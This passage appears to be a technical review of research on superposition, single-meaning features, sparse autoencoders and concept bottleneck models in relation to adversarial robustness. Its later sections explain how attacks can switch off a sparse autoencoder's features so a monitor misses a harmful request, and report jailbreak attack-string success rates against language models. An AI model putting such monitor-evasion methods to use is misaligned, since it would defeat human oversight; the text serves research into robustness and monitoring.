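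Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, with a simpler attack. The training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks whose vector length was 80% of the input's.

### Looking for superposition in image classifiers

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in for superposition. They reasoned that crowded features are harder to separate, so a lower error suggests less crowding. They tested ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and the rest to resist L2 changes of up to 1, 3 or 5. Whether the autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time, their error was lower for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis wrote that they had no hypothesis for what else could lower the error.

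A robust network's activations may be easier to rebuild because it uses fewer features at a time. This could make a difference even between two layers with no superposition, where every feature has its own direction at right angles to the rest. If a typical image activates 40 equally strong features in one layer and 20 in the other, an autoencoder limited to 32 features at a time misses a fifth of the activity in the first layer (measured by squared length) but can rebuild the second perfectly. Robust training could easily reduce the number of active features, since it teaches a network to ignore patterns that small changes can reverse. Activations that vary along fewer directions overall would also be easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, so a simple difference in scale can't explain the result.

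They also describe the networks incorrectly, giving the widths of ResNet-18's four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of ResNet-50. ResNet-18's stages have widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, and Stevinson and colleagues likewise give final widths of 512 for ResNet-18 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Either the widths or the name of the network must be wrong, so nobody could calculate features per neuron from these figures. The comparison between robustness levels still works if all the networks had the same design.

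If attacks exploit interference, attacked images should activate more features than ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis counted the active autoencoder features on 100,000 images in each condition:

| Layer | Unaltered | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
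| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The jump from 126 to 351 in the last stage is consistent with interference building up from layer to layer, but it also has a simpler explanation. A strong attack produces activations unlike any in the autoencoder's training data, and reconstructing them may take many features even if the network itself has no overlapping ones. The one-step attack added only two features in the last stage, a difference Gorton and Lewis attribute to the many-step attack's greater strength. A better test would compare successful and failed attacks that change the activations by the same amount.

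The researchers acknowledge that they had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network. They therefore tested only whether robustness affects superposition in ResNet-18, but the safety claim depends on whether superposition affects robustness.

Even the direction that they did test may not hold in general. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted features with a different measure. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, then calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is

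F = exp(−sum of pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. A layer is in superposition by this definition if F is larger than its number of neurons. The researchers checked F against the weights of 100 toy models and found a correlation of 0.94.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise F as well as lower it, whereas it should always lower F if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. With two classes, F rose to as much as double its original value, and with ten it fell by up to 60%. Narrow networks lost features and wide ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later ones gained many.

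This is a problem for the simple version of the theory but doesn't refute it. A network with unused dimensions can gain features without interference. For example, going from a quarter of a feature per neuron to half a feature doubles F but doesn't force any directions to overlap. Bereska and colleagues report their results relative to an ordinary network, which doesn't show whether a layer ran out of dimensions. Interference also depends on the angles between features, which F ignores. The two ResNet results may be compatible, since Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training shifts towards fewer features as tasks get harder, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes while CIFAR-10 has ten.

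### Predicting the attack from the arrangement of features

Stevinson and colleagues tested the more specific claim that overlaps determine which changes will fool a model. Their artificial task is a larger version of the one above. The input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network compresses the input to m dimensions with a matrix W_e, then scores each class c by taking the inner product of the compressed input with a direction w_c. Because adding up the evidence gives the correct class, they could recalculate it after every attack and discard any attack that had changed the correct class.

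Changing the input by δ changes class t's score relative to class s by

(w_t − w_s) · W_e δ = δ · W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

For a given length of δ, this is largest when δ points along W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the four-class example, the formula gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), the attack that used all four inputs.

They compared this prediction with the changes that a 50-step L2 attack found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. For random directions it was zero. An attack that estimates gradients only from changes in the scores also found changes fairly close to the prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.86 and 0.79 in the two larger settings.

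These numbers are less surprising than they look because the network is linear. The formula is its gradient, and a gradient attack will follow the gradient whether or not any features overlap. Better evidence for interference comes from experiments that changed the overlap. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

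In networks with two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Adding classes makes the task harder regardless of the number of dimensions, but that can't explain the whole drop, because a network with five dimensions and ten classes scored 87.2%.

The same theory could explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together doesn't change their inner products, so two networks whose directions have the same arrangement have the same best attacks, even if their individual neurons look unrelated. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together in the training data. When it appeared independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Linking the classes in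 pairs raised this to 33%. When the classes were linked in a ring, so that neighbours often appeared together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

On this account, a feature's fragility depends partly on where the network stores it, so the same feature could be safe in one network and a weak point in another. In Ilyas and colleagues' definition, by contrast, a feature is robust or fragile by itself. The theory could still fit their results with mislabelled images, because Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain overlapping combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn something real.

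### Is a shortage of dimensions to blame?

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. They calculated how an attack's pixel changes should affect each class score and compared the results with predictions based on the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original class and the attack's target because including them would have made the match look better than it was. In one case, an attack that changed the model's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted.

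The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for attacks with an L∞ limit of 2/255. "Overlap" is the average absolute cosine between class directions, and "match" is the correlation between the attack's predicted and measured effects.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Overlap | Match | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
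| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

The match gets much closer as the bottleneck narrows, and Stevinson and colleagues found the same trend on three other image sets and in two other network designs. This is partly due to geometry, because both sides of the comparison use the same class directions. With only two dimensions, an attack also has few ways to raise one class without moving the others in a predictable pattern.

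The last column matters more for safety. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions removed nearly all the avoidable overlap, since ten directions spaced as evenly as possible have a cosine of about −0.11 with each other. Yet robust accuracy rose by only about two points. Of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 20% correctly afterward with the narrowest bottleneck and about 15% with the widest.

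Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't a general result of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. That is fair, but the figures also show that overlap between features in the last layer wasn't what made these transformers easy to fool. That overlap affects the form of the attack but doesn't determine whether it succeeds. Overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control, could still be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, not that it is necessary, and the toy experiments support that claim.

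Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can also create an unintended bottleneck. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened it, the number of dimensions the transformer effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the match rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary training methods may create weaknesses in this way, but the warning needs a direct test, because a closer match was not associated with lower robust accuracy in the bottleneck experiment.

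Participants in the forum debate over the toy models also disagreed about network width. The critic argued that if superposition causes vulnerability, deep and narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow and wide ones with the same number of parameters and similar accuracy. He or she cited a study that had found the opposite. The other participant saw no reason to expect more superposition in the narrow networks if both kinds have the same number of neurons and learn the same features. The critic answered that a narrow layer must carry more information per neuron than a wide layer that carries the same total.

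Neither side measured how many features the layers stored, so the study can't settle the question. A deep network can spread its work over many layers, so no single layer has to hold everything. Depth could also affect robustness for reasons unrelated to storage. Still, the result is evidence against using width as a rough guide to vulnerability.

Features can also get mixed in a layer with enough dimensions to store them separately. In *Feature Purification* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li proposed that ordinary training leaves each neuron with one main feature and a faint mixture of many others. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its main feature and ±0.02 on each of 10,000 others. If an ordinary input contains 25 of those others, each with strength 1, their contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.1. But the 10,000 small weights have a combined L2 norm of 2, so an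 attacker who changes all of those features together can move the neuron twice as far as by changing the main feature alone by the same L2 amount. According to the theory, adversarial training removes the mixture and keeps the main feature.

Their proof covers a single layer, so they tested deeper networks by experiment. They trained the networks adversarially for 50 passes, then froze the layers below a chosen point and gave the remaining layers 50 passes of ordinary training. Robust accuracy returned to 0%, so the robust early layers did not protect the network. A further round of adversarial training restored robust accuracy. This supports the idea that ordinary training introduces something harmful at each depth, although accuracy alone is not enough to show that it is a mixture of features.

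If features overlap because the network has too few dimensions, as one theory holds, the network has to lose features to become robust, unless someone makes it larger. In the other theory, the overlap is a by-product of ordinary training, so a better training method could remove it and leave the useful features intact.

### If most neurons have one main job

Superposition became popular partly as an explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the best-known examples of such neurons, but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence. Preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7%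 have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an older image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. With a changed design but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas the theory of superposition would suggest that they combine unrelated things.

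Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promoted the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so the model still spreads facts widely, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

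These findings weaken one argument for the superposition account. Gorton and Lewis suggested that adversarially trained networks look more interpretable because they have less superposition, which lets each neuron have one meaning. If most neurons in ordinary networks already have one main meaning, there are fewer mixed meanings for adversarial training to separate, and the clearer pictures it produces need another explanation.

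They weaken the argument about attacks much less, because it concerns overlapping directions rather than neurons that respond to several features. Chan (2024), in *Superposition Is Not "Just" Neuron Polysemanticity*, explains that neurons can respond to several features even when the features' directions don't overlap. Suppose two neurons store two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron looks hard to interpret because it responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so there is no interference to exploit.

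Features can be crowded even when each neuron has a single clear job. The vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues tested have 12 layers of 1,536 neurons each. All 18,432 neurons add their outputs to the same 384 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be at right angles. Language models also have this crowding at their final step. Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 dimensions to choose among more than 128,000 words and word fragments.

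*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, found that weak activations matter little on ordinary text. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single dominant role, though some had several. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit on loss. In each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

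Both tests measure average behaviour on ordinary text, where small effects tend to cancel, but an attacker tries to make them add up. A neuron could therefore serve one main function when strongly active and still have weak responses that an attacker could exploit. Researchers would need to attack the neurons they have already described to find out how often this happens.

A good first test would be to run adaptive attacks on Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1, which have the same size and training data, although one has far more interpretable late layers. If the attacks fooled both equally often, that would be strong evidence that hard-to-interpret neurons were not what made the original easy to fool.

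## Whether features with a single meaning resist attack

Attacking Cammarata's two networks would be a more direct test than the closest published work. In that work, *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that monosemantic (single-meaning) features are "much more robust" than polysemantic ones. They tested robustness to wrong labels, noisy images and small training sets, none of which involves an attacker.

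### Gains against wrong labels and noise

Zhang and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 trained on unlabelled images to match different views of the same picture. They obtained single-meaning features in two ways. In the first, they repeated the training but allowed no negative features. Most features are then zero for any given image, and each tends to respond to images of one class. In the second, they kept the original network and added a sparse autoencoder that used 256 active features at a time.

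They then froze the features, replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones, and trained a linear classifier on top. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, for different shares of wrong labels:

| Features | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 63.1 | 56.4 | 34.4 |
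| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 45.9 |
| Non-negative training | 66.7 | 65.4 | 62.3 | 48.1 |

A classifier can still learn when 90% of the labels are wrong, because the errors are spread over 99 classes and the right label is still about 11 times as common as any one wrong label. Single-meaning features help a lot at this noise level and make almost no difference with clean labels. In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report nearly the same figures, with an uncertainty of about 0.2 points at the 90% level.

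The gains against noisy images were smaller. On test images with strong Gaussian noise, accuracy was 33.3% for non-negative training, 30.7% for the autoencoder and 28.9% for ordinary features. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the whole network on a tenth of the labelled images, the non-negative version scored 3.9 points higher on new images, although it fitted the training images less closely.

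It is less clear that the features have single meanings. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues took the images that activate it and measured the share belonging to the most common class. The share was 12.3% for non-negative training, 7.2% for the autoencoder and 1.0% for ordinary features. With 100 equally common classes, 1.0% is what any feature would score if every image activated it. Ordinary features are rarely exactly zero, so their low score may say more about how the measure counts activation than about how muddled they are. Even at 12.3%, seven out of eight activating images come from other classes. (A clear feature for "striped" would also score low, since many classes have stripes.)

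None of this measures adversarial robustness. Wrong labels harm the classifier during training but don't change the test images. Noisy test images are closer to an attack, but the noise is random rather than chosen to fool the network. The appendix to the 2024 version doesn't include a worst-case attack either. Without a test such as AutoAttack, it is unclear whether the networks are harder or easier to fool.

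### A theory that depends on the units

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theory of why single-meaning features resist noise. It uses two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is zero a fifth of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if x₁ is larger than x₂, and 0 if not. The single-meaning feature is x₁, and the mixed feature is x₁ − x₂. The paper scores how well a feature separates the two classes by

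J = (distance between the class means) / (σ₀σ₁)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the feature's standard deviations within each class. Without noise, J is 10.2 for the mixed feature and 6.2 for the single-meaning one. Noise of standard deviation λ in each input adds λ² to the variance of x₁ but 2λ² to the variance of x₁ − x₂, and the single-meaning feature overtakes the mixed one at λ ≈ 0.55.

That crossover depends on the units. Halving every value of a feature halves the distance between the means but divides σ₀σ₁ by four, so J doubles even though no classifier would improve. Dividing the distance by the square root of σ₀σ₁ instead avoids the problem. The mixed feature then scores higher at every noise level, with 2.8 against 1.6 without noise and 0.91 against 0.67 at λ = 0.55. In a larger simulation, with 40 inputs and 20 hidden units, Zhang and colleagues found that single-meaning features gave higher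 accuracy under noise, so the effect may be real even though this proof doesn't explain it.

In the two-input example, the mixed feature x₁ − x₂ resists attack better than x₁ alone. A classifier that checks whether x₁ − x₂ is positive gets every label right. An attacker can change its output only by changing which input is larger, which also changes the correct label, so this classifier has no adversarial examples. A classifier that uses only x₁ and outputs 1 whenever x₁ is above 0.4 gets the input (0.5, 0.1) right, but lowering x₁ by 0.15 changes its output to 0 even though x₁ is still larger than x₂. Mixing helps here because the label depends on both inputs, whereas in the four-class example of superposition it did harm by letting irrelevant inputs affect the score.

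### A fooled model and a fooled reading

In these experiments, the classifier uses the features to make its decision. In a language model, a sparse autoencoder usually analyzes a copy of the activations for a researcher or a monitoring system, and its output doesn't affect the model. An attack can therefore either make the model give a wrong answer or change only the features that the autoencoder detects, while the model still processes the text as before.

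Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂. The model's answer depends only on whether h₁ is positive, and the autoencoder's "weapons" feature is active when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.2. The feature is active at (1, 0.3), but an attack can turn it off without changing the answer by moving the activations to (1, 0.1). An attack that moves them to (−0.1, 1.4) instead flips the answer while the feature stays active.

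For a monitoring system, misreading a model's features can be a more serious failure than an error by the model itself, because someone who wants help with a harmful request needs the model to process the request correctly while the monitor fails to detect it.

### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied fooled readings. By their definition, an autoencoder's concepts are robust if texts with similar meanings produce similar features and texts with different meanings produce different ones. They measure the similarity of two texts by

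overlap = (number of features among the k strongest for both texts) / k

If k is 100 and the two texts share 25 of their strongest features, the overlap is 25%.

Li and colleagues tested Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), using autoencoders that others had trained. The texts were harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews, and generated sentences about art and science. The attacker had full access to the model and the autoencoder but could only change one token (a word or part of a word) or add one at the end. The researchers averaged the results over every possible position, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better than these averages.

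In the larger Gemma model, changing one token of a harmful request left only 20% to 30% overlap with the original features. An attack designed to reproduce the features of an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text's features. Li and colleagues could also manipulate more than 60% of the individual features they chose, and about 90% when they tried to switch a feature off. They consistently failed only at switching on the features with the lowest activations, many of which may never respond to any input.

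Overlap can exaggerate a change because it counts weak and strong features equally. If four features have strengths of 10, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and an attack replaces the three weak ones with others just as weak, the overlap drops to 25% although nearly all of the activity is unchanged. But strong features also changed rank. In one example, the third-strongest feature fell to 7,949th.

### How far the model's own activations moved

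Li and colleagues say that the attacks did not notably affect the model's activations, but their evidence is narrow. They trained a linear probe to recognise one broad property of each data set, such as whether a request is harmful, and applied it to 600 attacked texts. The share of cases the probe missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in four of the twelve combinations of model and data set it didn't rise. They also read some of the models' own summaries of attacked texts, which rarely reflected the inserted token.

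A probe measures one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so activations can move a long way in other directions without affecting it. The activations must have moved somewhat, because the autoencoder's output changed and depends only on them. The distance between the activations before and after the attack would have shown more directly how far they moved. Li and colleagues suggest that small edits cause disproportionate changes in the activations of deeper layers, which would explain why some attacks work better there. Some of the apparent errors in the autoencoder's output may therefore accurately reflect changes in the model's state.

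The probe's results show that the models retained information about the broad topic. The attacks were aimed at the autoencoder, so these results don't show that probes are safer than autoencoders.

### When a small edit reverses the meaning

Nobody can search directly through possible meanings, so Li and colleagues count edits to the text instead. They assume that

L₁ · edits ≤ change in meaning ≤ L₂ · edits

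for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. Changing "the guard is armed" to "the guard is not armed" takes one edit and reverses the meaning. Changing "a good film" to "a good movie" also takes one edit and changes almost nothing. A large enough L₂ covers both cases, but the assumption then allows any single edit to reverse a text's meaning, and a big change in the features after one edit is no longer evidence of an error.

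The overlap measure also handles "not" poorly. A good reading of the second sentence about the guard would probably keep the features for guards and weapons and add one for negation, so the overlap would stay high. But the overlap would be even higher if the reading missed the negation completely.

Some of the published attacks change the meaning of the text. One replaced "sales" with "defenses" in the business headline "Federated sales decline in August", and the headline's feature overlap with a sports headline rose from 27.1% to 61.3%. "Defenses" is an ordinary word in sports news, so the autoencoder's features arguably should have changed. In many other examples the new token is a piece of computer code. The sentence is still recognisable but contains something strange, and features that represent the text accurately might reflect that too.

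Li and colleagues also ran a gentler test in which another language model replaced one word with a synonym. Average overlap was still only 66% to 73%, though none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. The baseline for judging an overlap of 20% to 30% after an attack is therefore about 70%, not 100%.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found similar instability without an attacker. They placed up to five compatible adjectives before a noun and recorded which features were active on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, but typically 20% to 60% of the noun's features switched off, and the share grew as they added adjectives. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the network, so the model may have already used that information before the layer where the autoencoder was applied. Changes like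 these make it hard to treat an autoencoder's features as a list of the concepts in a text. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, also say that such features don't reliably have a single meaning.

Features can also fail by responding too little. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for changes that matter to a task but barely affect the features. A developer could raise the overlap scores by making every feature less sensitive, but that would add blind spots. A more robust dictionary needs features that stay stable when a word is replaced with a synonym but still respond when "not" is added.

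### Image classifiers under attack

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, trained autoencoders for image classifiers, with some autoencoder features standing for named concepts such as "beard". They then fooled the classifiers with a one-step attack, measured how far the concept scores shifted in each layer, and retrained one layer at a time on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images.

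In a vision transformer tested on photographs of faces, retraining the layer whose concept scores shifted most under attack raised accuracy on attacked images by 17.0 points, while retraining the layer whose scores shifted least raised it by 4.3. This suggests that the shifts in the scores reflected real damage inside the model. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet. In a ResNet-18, later layers tended to show larger shifts and gain more accuracy, but they also have many more weights to retrain, so the transformer result is better evidence. The attacker didn't try to keep the concept scores unchanged while changing the model's answer, so the experiment can't show whether the scores would stay accurate against an attacker who did.

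### Making the model compute through its features

If the model has to use the autoencoder's output, a change in the features also changes what the model does. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activations of one middle layer in each of six language models with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The attacker could see the whole model and added a short string of tokens to harmful requests. The median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for a gradient-based attack and from 19.35% to 9.7% for an attack without gradients.

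The benefit depended on which layer held the autoencoder and which automatic judge scored the answers. With an autoencoder in a late layer, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 23.9% of requests even without an attack string. On ready-made attack prompts, the average attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% by one judge's scores and from 44.8% to 41.4% by another's. A third judge's scores showed no meaningful difference.

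It is also unclear how adaptive the main attacks were. According to the text, the attacker prepared each string against the model with the autoencoder in place, but a caption describes the same figures as results for strings prepared against the original model. Saiyed and colleagues rule out gradient masking because gradients can pass through the autoencoder, but masking can also mean that the gradients guide the attack poorly. In Llama, successive gradients became 60% more alike and the attacker's final loss was 31% higher, which they describe as stagnation. An inactive feature also passes back no gradient, so the attacker can't use gradients to find what would switch it on. The improvement against the attack that doesn't use gradients is better evidence that the models became more robust.

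Even so, the protection may come from compression rather than from the meaning of the features. Attack strings prepared against the original Gemma 2 9B succeeded 77.3% of the time on that model, 21.2% with an autoencoder using about 310 active features, and 0.9% with 11 active features. Eleven features can't preserve everything in the original activations, and any compression that severe might break a finely tuned attack string. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) attributes greater robustness in classifiers to sparse representations, and a representation can be sparse even if nobody can name its features. A fair test would compare the autoencoder with a bottleneck that loses just as much information but whose features mean nothing to people.

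## Classifiers that decide through named concepts

A sparse autoencoder learns its own features, and people try to name them afterwards. With a concept bottleneck model, the developers choose the names first. They train a network to predict those concepts from an image, and the final decision can use nothing else. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a classifier as

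answer = f(g(x))

where the concept predictor g turns the image x into a list of concept scores, and the final part f turns that list into an answer.

They tried it on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The other was identifying 200 bird species in the CUB photo dataset from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answers.

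In sequential training, g learns the concept labels first, and f then learns to predict the answer from g's outputs. In joint training, both learn together from the sum of the answer loss and the concept loss, so mistakes in the answer also change how g computes the concepts. On the birds, the error rate was 24.3% for sequential training, 19.9% for joint training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, both bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

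A user can also correct a concept and see the answer change. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts per image cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

### What the bottleneck might filter out

A photograph can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, and the bird model reduces them to 112. This seems to leave little room for the invisible patterns that attackers exploit. An experiment by Koh and colleagues supports the idea, although it involved no attacker. They pasted each bird onto a new background, so that in training every species appeared in its own type of place, then shuffled the places at test time. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models got between 48% and 50% wrong. Many species share any given attribute, so each attribute had appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background less useful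 for predicting it.

The filtering was far from complete. The model got about 7% of attributes wrong, or about eight per bird, compared with about four on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues also wouldn't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a concept bottleneck makes a classifier harder to attack. They measured vulnerability by the size of the input gradient, which for a bottleneck is the product of how fast the concepts change with the pixels and how fast the answer changes with the concepts. They argued that this product must be smaller than an ordinary network's gradient because the step from pixels to concepts discards irrelevant variation.

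The argument assumes what it sets out to prove. An ordinary network's gradient splits into the same two parts at any layer, and the ordinary network in their experiments even has the same layers as the bottleneck. Discarding information doesn't limit the gradient either. A concept that switches from 0 to 1 when a single pixel passes a threshold ignores almost everything in the image, but near the threshold a minute change will flip it. They also measure the filtered information as

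H(answer | image, concepts) − H(answer | image)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. This difference is zero for every bottleneck, because the model computes the concepts from the image and they can't add anything to it.

The main objection is that the concept predictor is also a neural network that takes pixels as input. If a faint pattern in the training photographs helps to predict "crow", it probably helps to predict "black wings" too, and the predictor will learn it. This is especially likely with the bird data, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attribute labels. A network that can recognise the species from any cue can therefore predict all 112 attributes without using the wings or beak. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied explanation methods to trained bottlenecks and found that the concepts did not correspond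 to anything meaningful in the input.

A concept score can also carry information beyond the concept it names. If g gives "black wings" a score of 0.8 for crows and 0.9 for ravens, f can use the difference to tell the birds apart, although a reader would take both scores to mean "present". *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists this leakage as a known weakness of the original method.

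### How little the concepts need to change

Suppose a bottleneck has three concepts, "hooked beak", "black wings" and "long tail", and two species. The final layer gives species A the weights (2, 1, 0) and species B the weights (0, 1, 2). For one photograph the concept scores are (1, 1, 0.2). Species A scores 2 + 1 = 3 and species B scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so A leads by 1.6.

To find the smallest change that removes this lead, subtract A's weights from B's, which gives (−2, 0, 2). A change in this direction closes the gap fastest. The vector has length √8, or about 2.83, so

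smallest change = 1.6 / 2.83 ≈ 0.57

This lowers "hooked beak" by 0.4 and raises "long tail" by 0.4. The concept scores become (0.6, 1, 0.6) and both species score 2.2, so any further change in the same direction makes the answer B.

An attacker controls the pixels rather than the concepts, so the next step is to ask whether a small pixel change can move both scores by 0.4. Assume that each concept score is a linear function of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10-sized image, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and that the weights for the two concepts have opposite signs at half of the positions. At those positions, a single change lowers one concept and raises the other. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, the attacker can move each concept by

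1,536 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.48

which is more than enough. A limit of 7/255 would also do. As in the linear model worked through earlier, many small contributions add up, and the names of the concepts do nothing to prevent it.

An attack can also falsify a concept without changing the answer. In the example, "black wings" has a weight of 1 for both species, so an attacker could lower its score from 1 to 0 and A would still lead by 1.6. Anyone who read the concepts would then get a false description of the bird.

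### Wrong concepts behind a right answer

Sinha, Huai and colleagues studied attacks of this kind in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022). They changed the pixels to erase concepts the model had detected, introduce absent ones, or both, while keeping the predicted answer the same. In a hospital, a false report of large bone spurs could lead to unnecessary treatment even if the overall grade was right.

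They tested handwritten digits, the CUB birds and knee X-rays. Their defence is adversarial training against the changes that cause the largest concept errors. They combined it with joint training and with a hybrid schedule, in which the concept predictor trains alone for the first half and the whole model trains together for the second. The table shows the percentage of targeted concepts that the attack erased (on the X-rays, the percentage whose value it changed by more than a set threshold):

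| Training | Digits | Birds | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Hybrid | 51 | 59 | 54 |
| Adversarial, joint | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Adversarial, hybrid | 18 | 23 | 1 |

The concepts were therefore fragile, like the features that sparse autoencoders detect in text. Adversarial training helped a great deal as a defence, but on the birds it raised the joint model's error rate from 19% to 27% for species and from 13% to 19% for attributes.

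Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack than sequential training, because jointly trained concepts are more likely to have spurious links to the answer. The table supports this, but another of their tests contradicts it. In that test, an attack on the X-rays designed to disturb all the concepts at once changed them by 1.06 on average in the sequential model and by 0.57 in the joint one.

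The size of the attacks is also uncertain. The stated limit for the bird images is 0.2 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51/255, more than six times the usual 8/255. But the erasure attack took at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001 each, so it should not have changed any pixel by more than 0.1. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 should then have made no difference, yet the success rate rose from 65% to 99%, so at least one of these settings must be wrong.

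None of these attacks were designed to change the classifier's answer, so the results can't show whether a bottleneck makes that answer easier or harder to change.

### Accuracy under attack

Rasheed and colleagues compared sequential and joint bottlenecks with an ordinary network under projected gradient descent attacks. On the bird images, the ordinary network was the most accurate without an attack and under the weakest attacks, with L∞ limits of 0.0005 to 0.001. At a limit of 0.005, the sequential bottleneck was 9.0 percentage points more accurate than the joint one and 10.7 points more accurate than the ordinary network. On handwritten digits, it was 3.7 points more accurate than the ordinary network under stronger attacks.

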